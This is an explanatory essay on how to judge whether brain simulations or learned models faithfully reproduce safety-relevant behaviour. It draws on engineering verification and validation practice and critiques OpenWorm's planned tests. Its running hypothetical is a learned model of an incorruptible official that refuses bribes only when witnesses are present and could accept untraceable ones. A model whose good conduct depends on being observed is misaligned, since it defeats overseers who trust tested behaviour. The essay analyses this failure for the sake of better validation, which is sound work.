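# How to tell whether a large brain simulation or learned model reproduces the behaviour that matters for safety

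## What does it mean to say that a simulation is faithful?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates how activity in all or part of a nervous system changes over time. Neuroscientists have written such programs for the roundworm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, regions of the mouse brain and, with drastic simplifications, the human brain. Other researchers leave out the anatomy and train a machine-learning model on recordings of brain activity or records of an animal's or person's behaviour. Both kinds of model represent a real system, called the target system, and users want to know how far they can rely on the model to do what the target would do. Scientists usually express this by asking whether the model is faithful. That word covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not bear on another.

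Consider a government official who approves building contracts. Contractors have offered her money a dozen times over twenty years, and she has turned it down every time. Researchers now build a model of her, either from a scan of her brain or from everything she has written and said, and they report that the model would refuse bribes too. Her ministry wants to let the model approve contracts. The researchers' statement could mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

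1. The parts match measurements. The model's nerve cells and connections have the shapes, strengths and electrical responses that researchers measured in her brain, or in tissue like hers.
2. The model predicts recorded activity. Given the sights and sounds that reached her during a recording session, it produces the brain activity that the instruments picked up.
3. The model behaves like her in tested conditions. In the interviews and staged offers that the researchers tried on both, it refused when she refused.
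4. The model behaves like her in new conditions and after interventions. It would also refuse a sum ten times larger, or an offer made while her child is ill, and a drug or a night without sleep would change its conduct as it would change hers.

The ministry is relying on the model to match the official's behaviour in new conditions, including ones the researchers did not test. Suppose every staged bribe was offered where someone might have overheard. The official refuses because she thinks bribery is wrong, while the model refuses because refusals were correlated with the presence of witnesses in the data used to build it. Their answers would agree in all of these tests but differ once an offer could not be traced.

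One of these claims can be true of a model even when the claims before it are not. A program might match the official's answers in interviews without simulating any neurons. Even a simulation with many carefully measured neurons might not produce any recognisable behaviour.

People who model much simpler animals set the same high standard. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as the real worm would, and should keep behaving like a worm over time without its errors accumulating. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) propose judging whether scientists understand a neural circuit partly by whether they can simulate its activity under varied inputs and, separately, whether they can predict what happens after someone silences particular neurons or severs connections. A perturbation test compares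 a model with its target after the same deliberate change to both.

### Neurons, connectomes and two ways to build a model

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron collects signals mainly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. The signal is usually a spike, a brief electrical pulse. When it reaches a synapse, a contact point with another cell, the neuron typically releases a chemical that makes the other cell more or less likely to spike. One neuron may connect to thousands of others. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of neurons at about 300 in the worm, 140,000 in the fruit fly, 70 million in the mouse and 86 billion in a human being. Complete connectomes exist only for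 small animals such as the worm and the fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre.

To make a map run, a modeller needs an equation for each neuron. One of the simplest spiking-neuron models is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps track of a single number, the voltage u across the cell's membrane. Incoming current I pushes u up or down, and meanwhile u leaks back toward its resting value:

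τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away and R how strongly the current acts. When u reaches a threshold, the model neuron emits a spike and u drops to a reset value. The spike then changes the current into each neuron downstream by an amount that depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse between them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond. The equation leaves out ion channels (the pores whose opening and closing generate a real spike) and the neuron's branching shape, and the model neuron does not fire in bursts as some real cells do. Models of the Hodgkin–Huxley type, which simulate the channels explicitly, can need from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per neuron per millisecond.

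A connectome does not supply the numbers in these equations. Electron microscopy shows where the synapses are but, as Jain and Lichtman explain, reveals little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can also reconfigure a whole circuit without any structural change that a standard microscope would detect. Modellers must get synaptic strengths and other missing values from other experiments, or infer them.

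A measured brain simulation starts from facts about the brain's parts, such as how its neurons are connected. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley built in 2024 from the wiring diagram of an entire fly brain. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, let activity spread through the network, and compared the result with recordings from real flies. The match was reasonable for feeding and grooming, but most of the virtual brain stayed silent, and the model produced no flying, learning or courtship.

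The builder of a learned model chooses a flexible network and lets an optimisation procedure set the parameters until the output fits recordings or behaviour. No unit in the network has to correspond to a particular cell. Such a model can in principle capture dynamics that conventional equations leave out, but it needs a great deal of data. Even for the worm, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many neural recordings as now exist. Many models combine the two approaches, taking their wiring from a connectome and fitting the unknown quantities to recordings. For the official, only a learned model is feasible today, because no human connectome exists.

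### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took a distinction from computer science that the field still uses. A simulation mimics the outward results of a system. An emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. They give a strict version in a footnote. Describe the brain by a state x, which changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

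x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model that works differently inside but produces matching outputs because G happens to compensate for the difference.

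Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace, or report that there was none. They attribute this difference to an information bottleneck. A diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the author's brain, so many different internal mechanisms are consistent with the same text.

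This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it makes the emulation look slightly better than it is. People also invent memories, and a faithful emulation would do so about as often as the person it copies. The bottleneck is still hard to dispute. If the official's diary records twelve refusals, a model trained on it can write a thirteenth in her voice, but the text gives little sign of whether her reasons helped produce it.

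Neither kind of model has to repeat its target moment by moment. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. They therefore accept an emulation that departs from the original, provided it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that exact activity and behaviour, like the weather, may be predictable only over short periods, while their long-run distribution, like the climate, stays predictable. So a model of the official can decline a bribe in other words, or a minute later, and still be faithful. It fails if it declines only nine offers in ten where she declines them all, and a comparison of average behaviour could easily miss this because she is so rarely offered bribes.

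The definition of emulation also leaves open what level of description is suitable. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale the details stop mattering to the larger-scale dynamics, just as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. They do not claim to know what that scale is, and they mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap, most participants expected to need a model somewhere between a spiking network and one that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two suspected that protein complexes might matter, at least at first. Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved in 2025.

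People use these terms inconsistently. When it isn't being contrasted with emulation, "simulation" means any computer model run forward in time. Schons, who led the 2025 project, writes in the essay that large language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Schons says that in a sense they are, because they replicate some human behaviour. Only the second statement fits the definition.

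### What a minimal brain emulation contains

Zanichelli and colleagues set a baseline for which models qualify, which they call the "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all the neurons of the brain, with its wiring constrained by an accurate synapse-level connectome. It must also represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (model neurons without spatial extent, such as integrate-and-fire neurons), and run at the timescale on which neurons spike. Their threshold for "whole brain" has changed from 90 per cent of neurons in one version of their text to 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of brain volume on the project's website.

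Meeting the baseline for a minimal brain emulation does not show whether the emulation is accurate. Faithfulness, in this usage, is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match a biological reference. A model could have every neuron in place but the wrong synaptic strengths, and still count as a minimal brain emulation without doing anything its target does.

The baseline also does not require plasticity, the lasting change in synapses with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues note elsewhere that emulations without long-term plasticity cannot form new memories, so a model of the official built to the minimum might not remember a contractor it had met the day before. Schons asks for more in the essay, including plasticity, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, and adds that no existing model has all of these components.

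Sandberg and Bostrom had graded success by results as well as by contents. Their scale runs from a list of parts, through a "functional" emulation that shows basic activity such as sleep and waking states, to a "species generic" emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation ranks above these. Its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. A species-generic emulation would be of little use to the ministry, because taking bribes is within the range of human behaviour. The individual standard helps more, but it is relative to other brains, so a model could resemble the official more than it resembles anyone else and still be easier to corrupt than she is.

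### Words for checking a model

Engineers who simulate airflow have settled terms for checking a simulation. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* takes most of its definitions from a 1998 guide by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the chosen equations, so a program can pass even if those equations are the wrong ones. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Validating a model of the official for studying how she recognises faces therefore does not validate it for approving contracts. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output agrees better with data, and data used this way can no longer serve as an independent test. Brain researchers do not always use these terms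 in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues, for example, discuss comparing models with neural recordings under the heading "Verification", where an engineer would write "validation".

The glossary uses "prediction" only for the use of a model under conditions for which nobody has validated it. It adds that verification and validation cannot formally provide an estimate of accuracy under those conditions, and that the best a user can do is point to the verification results and the most similar validated case. The ministry would be in this position with its first untraceable bribe.

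Local accuracy means that a model's parts (its cells, synapses and small circuits) match measurements of the same parts in the target. System-level fidelity means that the whole model behaves like the whole target, including under new conditions. Safety-relevant behaviour is behaviour that determines whether people can trust a system, such as honesty, restraint when nobody is watching, and a sensible response to an unfamiliar situation. The ministry's question is about system-level fidelity for one safety-relevant behaviour, so local accuracy, even across a thousand synapses, is only indirect evidence.

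Calling a simulation faithful also requires specifying what it is faithful to. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) discusses models that replace large populations of neurons with their average activity, and distinguishes faithfulness to a more detailed simulator from agreement with measured brain signals. A simplified model can preserve the properties of the detailed simulator and still fail to reproduce a brain scan, because the detailed simulator rests on its own assumptions. The measurements are also an imperfect standard, since they are partial and depend on the instrument.

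### The interest for AI safety

Some researchers hope that a system built on the human brain would have human restraint as well as human ability. Mineault and colleagues note that people cope with conditions far from their experience, explore without doing much harm, understand what others mean and cooperate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking during a critical period, and mentions a possible longer-term role as a "ground-truth" for human values. Mineault and colleagues also concede that a naive copy would reproduce human vices, so a faithful model of a corrupt official would also be corrupt. They add that the safety value of brain-and-body models depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. Schons took up the subject mainly because of concern about advanced AI, but is now less certain that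 emulation will help, given the speed of AI development. According to the Allen Institute, scientists expect that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could arrive in three to eight years, and that a human one is probably a few decades off.

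## How do engineers decide whether to trust a simulation?

The ministry wants to rely on a model in conditions that nobody has tested. Engineers have the same problem when they simulate events they cannot stage, such as a fire spreading through a high-rise office building or the failure of a nuclear plant's containment structure. They deal with it through a sequence of checks. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) sets out these checks for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Standards from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) cover much of the same material. Engineers first decide what the model has to get right. They then check the program, fit its unknown parameters, test it on fresh data and estimate how uncertain the result is. Finally, they judge how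 much the intended use differs from the conditions they tested.

### Choosing an output and checking the program

A simulation may produce millions of numbers when a decision depends on only one of them. Engineers call that output the quantity of interest. *Introduction to VVUQ* (verification, validation and uncertainty quantification), a teaching example from ASME (2026), uses a ball fired from a launcher at 50 metres per second. The quantity of interest is the distance the ball travels, and the prediction has to be accurate to within 7 metres. An error in the ball's maximum height would not matter. For the ministry, the quantity of interest might be how often the model accepts an untraceable bribe, in which case it would not matter how well the model reproduces the official's reading speed.

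Oberkampf and colleagues recommend planning the tests with a ranking table, a method from nuclear reactor safety. Specialists list the physical processes that could affect the quantity of interest, rank them by importance, and note whether the equations, the checks on the program and the available experiments are adequate for each. If no experiment covers a high-ranking process, the team learns of the gap before anyone has a result to defend. A table for the official might include her fear of exposure and any debts at home.

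Verification comes next. The computer calculates the ball's motion in small time steps, and each step adds a little error. ASME repeats the calculation with steps from half a second down to a twentieth of a second, then extrapolates to the answer that an infinitely short step would give. Even at the shortest step, the estimated numerical error is about 2.8 metres, and better knowledge of air or gravity would not remove it. A brain simulation that updates each neuron's voltage in steps has the same kind of error, and a spike that arrives late can change activity in downstream neurons.

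Nobody can prove that a large program contains no mistakes. Oberkampf and colleagues compare verification to building a legal case, in which a team gathers documented evidence that the program works. They put verification before validation because errors can cancel out. If a program overstates both a ball's speed and the drag on it, the simulated ball may still land in the right place.

### Calibration and independent tests

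Engineers rarely know all of a model's inputs exactly. In ASME's example, they know the ball's drag coefficient, a measure of how strongly the air slows it, only to within 10 per cent. They could calibrate the model by adjusting this number until the simulated ball lands where the real one did. Oberkampf and colleagues consider calibration useful where engineers understand the physics poorly, as with the joints between the parts of a structure.

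But agreement that comes from tuning does not test the model. Suppose the real ball flew into a headwind that the equations leave out. A higher drag coefficient would make up for the missing wind, and the model would match every throw that afternoon, but its predictions would be wrong as soon as the wind changed direction.

Independent data come from validation experiments, which Oberkampf and colleagues treat as a distinct type of experiment, designed to test a simulation. Modellers use the simulation to decide what to measure and where to put the instruments, and they calculate the expected result in advance. They plan the experiment with the experimenters, but each side obtains its results independently. Oberkampf and colleagues give a correct prediction made in this way much more weight than agreement found afterwards.

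Engineers also rule out measurements that depend on the model under test when validating a simulation. Experimenters who cannot measure the temperature inside a shocked material sometimes calculate it with a shock-wave program. They cannot then use that temperature to validate the program. A neuroscientist would make the same mistake by using a circuit model to fill in the activity of unrecorded neurons and then counting the filled-in activity as evidence for the model.

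Some experiments are worth doing because the model will probably fail them. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend testing just outside the region where a model seems to work, to find the boundary. They think knowing where a model is unreliable is about as important as knowing where it is acceptable. Researchers who tested their model of the official only with clumsy bribes in a crowded office would not learn where the model stops working.

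### From single parts to the complete system

Full tests of a complex machine are often impractical, so engineers break the machine into a validation hierarchy. Oberkampf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypersonic cruise missile. Unit problems, at the bottom, each involve one physical process and a simple shape, such as smooth airflow over a plain body. Benchmark cases combine a few processes, such as that airflow and the wearing away of a heat shield. The next level tests working subsystems, such as the missile's actual thermal protection, and the top level tests the complete missile.

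Evidence is weaker for complete systems than for unit problems. In a unit problem, experimenters can control the conditions, measure nearly everything the program needs as input, and repeat the test until they know the size of their errors. A flight test costs far more, takes place in whatever weather there is, and leaves more inputs unmeasured, which gives modellers more numbers to adjust. Oberkampf and colleagues consider a true validation experiment on a complete complex system extremely difficult, if not impossible. High-quality validation experiments are usually practical only for unit problems and benchmark cases.

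Engineers therefore base their confidence in the whole largely on inference from its parts. Oberkampf and colleagues admit that this reasoning suits linear systems, in which effects add up, and is weaker when the parts interact in strongly nonlinear ways. This is a serious limitation for brain simulations, because a neuron's threshold is nonlinear and most neurons sit in loops that feed their output back to them.

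For a brain, tests of single cells and small circuits measure local accuracy, and only tests at the top of the hierarchy measure system-level fidelity. Data at the top are easier to collect for brains than for missiles, because anyone can film an animal or interview a person. But data on behaviour in the conditions that matter are scarce. For example, researchers could record the official at work for a year without seeing a bribe.

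### Comparing a simulation with noisy data

Once engineers have a prediction and a measurement, they have to decide what the gap between them means. The ASME standard known as V&V 20 gives a method for one variable under one set of conditions. It starts with the comparison error E, the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D

Several things contribute to E. The model's equations may be wrong, which is the error that engineers want to find. The simulated value also contains numerical error and the effects of uncertain inputs, and the measured value contains measurement error. If these last three are independent, engineers can combine their standard uncertainties into a validation uncertainty:

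u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The error due to the model itself then probably lies within one or two u_val of E.

Suppose a simulated neuron fires 42 spikes per second and the real one fires 40, so the difference, E, is 2. If the numerical uncertainty is 0.5, the input uncertainty 1.0 and the measurement uncertainty 1.2, the combined uncertainty, u_val, is √(0.25 + 1.00 + 1.44), or about 1.64. The range within one u_val of E is 0.36 to 3.64, which excludes zero, but the range within two is −1.28 to 5.28, which includes it. Engineers commonly use two, which corresponds to roughly 95 per cent confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution. By that convention, the engineer cannot distinguish the model's error from zero or from 5 spikes per second.

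Suppose a worse electrode raises the measurement uncertainty to 4, which increases u_val to about 4.15. A model that predicted 48 spikes per second would then pass by the same convention. With good enough instruments and tighter inputs, the original prediction of 42 would fail, even though the model had not changed. Poor data make it easier for a model to pass, so Oberkampf and colleagues allow only weak conclusions when the error estimates for either the simulation or the experiment are large. Rare behaviour causes the same problem, since a dozen refused bribes are compatible with a wide range of true refusal rates.

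ASME's ball example shows why passing this kind of test cannot settle a decision. To find the effect of uncertain inputs, ASME runs the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the air density, drag coefficient, launch speed and launch angle at random from their likely ranges. The predicted distances average 86.61 metres, with a standard deviation of 5.89. Ten real launches average 80.26 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.01, so the model overshoots by 6.35 metres. The uncertainties, combined with the numerical error as V&V 20 prescribes, come to about 6.8 metres. This is more than the overshoot, so the comparison has not detected any fault in the model.

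Yet the model fails ASME's requirement. When ASME adds the overshoot to the combined uncertainty, the prediction is accurate only to within about 13 metres, and the user needs 7. ASME recommends determining the drag coefficient more precisely, because it has the strongest effect on the distance, and shortening the time step, then measuring the overshoot again. If the overshoot stayed the same, even perfect inputs and a perfect numerical solution would not be enough, because the 6.35-metre overshoot plus the scatter in the measurements exceeds 7 metres.

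People who call a model "validated" may mean either of two things. Oberkampf and colleagues use the word only for measuring the disagreement between model and experiment, and leave open whether the disagreement is acceptable. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, requires the output to be accurate enough for the model's purpose throughout the range of conditions in which people intend to use it. The ministry needs validation in Sargent's sense.

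### Predicting outside the tested conditions

A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. Oberkampf and colleagues compare this with the application domain, the range in which someone wants to use the model. In most engineering design, the validation domain covers the whole application domain. Sometimes the two overlap only partly, as when engineers predict how a new car body will crumple or how a probe will enter another planet's atmosphere. Oberkampf and colleagues believe that for many high-consequence systems the two do not overlap at all.

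Engineers have no general way to measure how far a new case lies from the tested ones. Oberkampf and colleagues call this "a topological question applied to an ill-defined space". For example, the official might treat a bribe ten times as large exactly like the smaller ones, although the change looks large. But removing the witnesses, which changes only one detail of the scene, could reverse the model's answer.

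Outside that domain, most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) distinguish this epistemic uncertainty from aleatory uncertainty, the ordinary variation between trials. Repeating a test gives a more precise estimate of an average but no information about a process the test never triggers. For example, testing the model with a thousand more witnessed bribes would not tell the ministry how it behaves in private.

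Oberkampf and colleagues conclude that a model used this far outside tested conditions must have given "the right answers for the right reasons" where engineers could test it. They are not convinced that calibration, or fitting parameters to data, is a good basis for such predictions. This counts against learned models, whose parameters all come from fitting. Good results on data held back from the fit validate a learned model only for conditions like those in the data. There is more reason to think that a simulation built from measurements gives right answers for the right reasons, provided its developers did not tune the unknown synaptic strengths until the behaviour looked correct.

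Statisticians have tried to account for a model's flaws explicitly. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for them. In a slightly simplified form, their equation for a measurement y under conditions x is:

y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulation's output, θ stands for its unknown parameters and ε is measurement error. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, which the National Academies define as the difference between model and reality that remains even at the best input settings. Without δ, calibration adjusts the parameters to compensate for every flaw in the model, as it adjusted the drag coefficient to compensate for the headwind. Including δ allows part of the misfit to be attributed to the model itself. Near the existing data, the corrected model usually predicts better and gives a more realistic range of error.

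The correction is much less dependable far from the observations. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent δ with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that passes close to the observed errors and fills in between them. Far from any observation, the curve returns to the average error the statistician assumed at the start, often zero. If engineers tested the ball between 20 and 50 metres per second, δ could describe the model's errors at those speeds, but not for a ball travelling faster than sound, where drag rises steeply.

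Even where test data exist, a high drag coefficient with a small discrepancy may fit them as well as a low coefficient with a large discrepancy, and the two versions can predict very different results for an untested throw. The National Academies note that a model with a discrepancy term can make predictions for conditions nobody has observed. Those predictions depend on an assumption about how the discrepancy carries over to the new conditions, and that assumption cannot be checked against the data.

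### Matching the evidence to the risk

The amount of evidence a model needs depends on its use. ASME (2026) says that V&V 40, its standard for medical devices, is based on the principle that a model's credibility should be in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how bad the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. Engineers apply the standard to one stated use at a time, so a model can be credible enough for one decision but not for another.

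ASME's worked example for this standard is the tibial tray, the part of a knee implant that sits on the shinbone. Engineers simulate a fatigue test to find which tray size is the worst case, then physically test that size. An incorrect simulation could lead them to test the wrong size, which might have serious consequences, but the physical test also provides evidence that the tray is strong enough. If the manufacturer skipped that test, the same simulation would need much stronger evidence to support it.

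The ministry could use its model to pick out contracts for a person to review, or it could let the model award contracts without review. It could also use the model only for stationery contracts and never for bridges. These choices affect how much evidence the ministry needs before it trusts the model, even if the model stays the same.

In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies use a similar risk-informed framework when they include simulations in their applications. In an accompanying webinar, the FDA explained that the guidance covers how to use the ASME standard. The guidance applies to physics-based and mechanistic models but not to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility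 of CM&S in Device Submissions*. It could therefore cover a simulation built from measured ion channels, but would not cover a network trained only on a patient's brain recordings.

An official body can decide how much evidence to ask for based on the risk, but engineers may not be able to run the tests that would supply it. The uses that call for the most evidence are often the hardest to stage in a test.

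### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some critics think the word "validation" implies too much. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can prove that a computer model of a natural system is true, such as a model that predicts how groundwater might carry waste away from an underground store. They used "verify" in its everyday sense of proving something true, a stronger meaning than engineers give it.

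Oreskes and colleagues argued from the fact that natural systems are open. A geologist samples the rock in a few boreholes and has to infer the rest, and influences from outside the model's boundaries can change the result. A correct prediction doesn't prove the model right, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors may have cancelled. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of the many supporting assumptions. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree but never prove it, and that models are mainly valuable for helping scientists explore ideas and find weak points.

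A brain is an open system in this sense. Hormones, illness and other people all act on it, and the modeller has measured only some of the quantities inside it.

Oberkampf and colleagues accept most of Oreskes's argument. They agree that a physical model can be disproved but never proved correct, and that a validation result only records how the model performed in cases already tested. The usual reply to Oreskes is that engineers need to know whether a particular output is accurate enough for a stated purpose, not whether the model is true. A bridge designer with plenty of measurements from similar bridges can often show that an output is accurate enough.

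The reply is convincing when the purpose falls within the validation domain. It is less convincing for the ministry, whose purpose includes bribes unlike any it has tested. Another mechanism could have produced the same answers in the tests, which is a practical problem here because the two mechanisms may lead to different decisions about a contract.

### Validation tests for brain models

Neuroscientists have begun to turn these practices into software. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for brain science, hosts a catalogue of models and of tests that users can run on them. According to EBRAINS's *Validate models*, the tests use a framework called SciUnit, which is based on unit testing in programming. In unit testing, developers write small automatic tests for each piece of a program and rerun them after every change. A SciUnit test contains a set of experimental data, code that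 converts the model's output into a comparable form, and a measure of the difference between the two. In EBRAINS's example, a user downloads a model of one neuron from the hippocampus, runs a test on it and uploads the score.

An EBRAINS test produces a score for how much a simulation disagrees with an experiment. This makes comparisons repeatable and lets people see how several models do on the same test, but someone still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. EBRAINS warns that the score alone often gives little idea of how the simulation differed from the experiment, and its tests can also produce figures and tables. The definition of a test doesn't record whether the modeller had already used the same data for calibration, so users have to find that out for themselves.

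OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, has planned something closer to a full validation hierarchy. Its design document *DD010* (2026) sets out four tiers of tests that contributors' changes to the simulation will have to go through.

| Tier | What the test compares | Agreement required | If a change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single cells | Electrical responses of individual neurons | Within about 20% | Warning only |
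| 2a. Circuit | Correlations in activity between pairs of neurons | r above 0.5 | Blocked |
| 2b. Neuropeptides | Effect of switching off neuropeptide release | r above 0.3 | Blocked, once the simulation includes neuropeptides |
| 3. Behaviour | Speed, body-wave length, frequency, amplitude and gait | Within 15% of the real average | Blocked |
| 4. Interventions | Effects of killing or silencing neurons, or of mutations | Right direction in at least 70% of cases | Advisory at first |

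The bottom tier is incomplete even for this tiny animal, because only about seven of its more than a hundred classes of neuron have suitable electrical recordings. For the others, OpenWorm plans to check that each model neuron's currents fit the ion-channel genes that the real cell expresses. This would catch a model neuron whose largest current flows through a channel that the real cell lacks. The check gives weaker evidence than a recording, because a gene's activity does not determine how many working channels are in the membrane.

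OpenWorm adds the fourth tier to the engineers' hierarchy because a model can reproduce normal behaviour for the wrong reasons, with one badly chosen parameter making up for another. Perturbation tests can expose this. In the project's early phases, though, a failed test of normal movement can block a change, but a failed perturbation test can't.

OpenWorm rejects a single overall score, since a model could do very well on one measure and badly on the rest. It also requires contributors to set their thresholds before they see the model's output. It is less careful about calibration. The prescribed workflow lets contributors tune the simulated body to minimise its error on the same movement measures that the behavioural tier later uses to score the model. Unless contributors hold back some of the worm recordings from tuning, a pass would show only that the tuning had worked.

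The 15 per cent tolerance for movement is too loose for its target, which is an average over a large number of worms. Researchers know that average much more precisely than they can predict one worm. With 1,000 animals and a spread of 20 per cent, the standard error of the average is about 0.6 per cent. OpenWorm justifies the tolerance by the variation between individual worms, which is typically 15 to 25 per cent, and argues that a closer match would overfit the model to one animal. But a model that was 15 per cent too slow would be a poor model of the typical worm, even if some individual worms are that slow.

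### The threshold of 0.5

For its circuit test, OpenWorm plans to run the simulation for 60 seconds without any stimulus and calculate how closely the activity of each neuron follows that of every other. This gives a table of correlations with 302 rows and 302 columns, one for each neuron. The result of the test depends only on r, the correlation between this table and one from real worms. If r is 0.5 or lower, the change fails.

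OpenWorm chose 0.5 because separate recordings of real worms agree with each other only at an r of 0.6 to 0.8, so a model above 0.5 is getting close to the limit that the data allow. The general idea is sound, because no model can be expected to match a recording better than a second recording does, but 0.5 is below the bottom of that range. At an r of 0.5, a straight-line relation with the model's values accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in the real ones, compared with 36 to 64 per cent for a second recording. The threshold also needs a negative control, a deliberately wrong model that shows how high r can go without the right wiring.

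OpenWorm attributes both the table and the range of 0.6 to 0.8 to Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, but that article describes different data. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light, in immobilised worms, and measured how other neurons responded. Their atlas covers only the head, where it includes 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible. They also recorded spontaneous activity for a side comparison, using separate worms and brighter light. The text of the article does not give a figure of 0.6 to 0.8 for the agreement between recordings. OpenWorm also describes that figure inconsistently. Its design document refers to recordings from worms of the same genotype, while its *How We Know It's Working* refers to repeated recordings of the same worm, which one would expect to agree more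 closely.

OpenWorm's sample code requests the "signal propagation atlas", which records how neurons respond when others are stimulated, but labels the result a correlation matrix. The correlation between two neurons is the same in both directions, whereas activating neuron A may excite B even if activating B does nothing to A. If contributors built the test this way, they would be comparing two different quantities, and even a perfect simulation of the worm might score below 0.5.

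The neuropeptide test has a similar flaw. It uses a mutant worm that, according to OpenWorm, lacks only neuropeptide signalling. But Randi and colleagues explain that the mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines, which include dopamine and serotonin. Switching off only neuropeptides in the model would therefore not match the mutation.

The mismatch in the circuit test is easy to fix. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) reports stimulating the neurons of a simulated circuit one at a time and comparing the responses with those in the atlas. OpenWorm could do the same, or keep its correlations and obtain recordings of spontaneous activity to compare them with.

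Most of the OpenWorm tests do not run yet. The design document lists the scripts for all four tiers as still to be created, and the software for analysing movement has been dormant since 2020. In its roadmap, OpenWorm describes a working simulation with 302 identical neurons and runs of 15 milliseconds, and states that the resulting movement has been validated against recordings of real worms. A crawling worm takes about two seconds to complete one body wave, so a 15-millisecond run covers less than 1 per cent of a wave.

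## Why can accurate parts give an inaccurate whole?

OpenWorm plans to test its simulated neurons one at a time before it tests the crawling worm. Even if every neuron passes, the worm could still crawl wrongly. Connected neurons amplify some errors and cancel others, and a modeller can't tell which will happen from the accuracy of each part alone.

### Feedback

Most neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, belong to loops in which a cell excites other cells that excite it in turn. In the simplest version, a group of neurons receives one unit of input from outside, plus a fraction w of its own activity x. The fraction w is the gain of the loop:

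x = 1 + w·x, so x = 1/(1 − w)

At a gain of 0.90 the steady response is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. Suppose an experimenter measures the gain as 0.90 when it is really 0.95. This error of about 5 per cent would be very good for a biological measurement, but the simulated response will be half the real one. If the loop runs through four synapses in turn, each needs to be only about 1.4 per cent too weak to produce this error. At a gain of 1 or above there is no stable response, and activity grows until something outside the equation stops it, such as the cells' maximum firing rate.

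An error in the gain, w, also makes the timing wrong. If activity in an unconnected group would fade with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the loop lengthens that time constant to 10/(1 − w) milliseconds, which is 100 milliseconds at a gain of 0.90 and 200 at 0.95.

Inhibitory feedback, in which a group's activity dampens itself, doesn't have this effect. The gain is then negative, and changing it from −9.0 to −9.5 lowers the response from 0.100 to about 0.095, so the response changes by roughly the same percentage as the gain. Brains contain both excitatory and inhibitory loops, and how far errors grow depends on the balance between them, which can't be determined from a wiring diagram alone.

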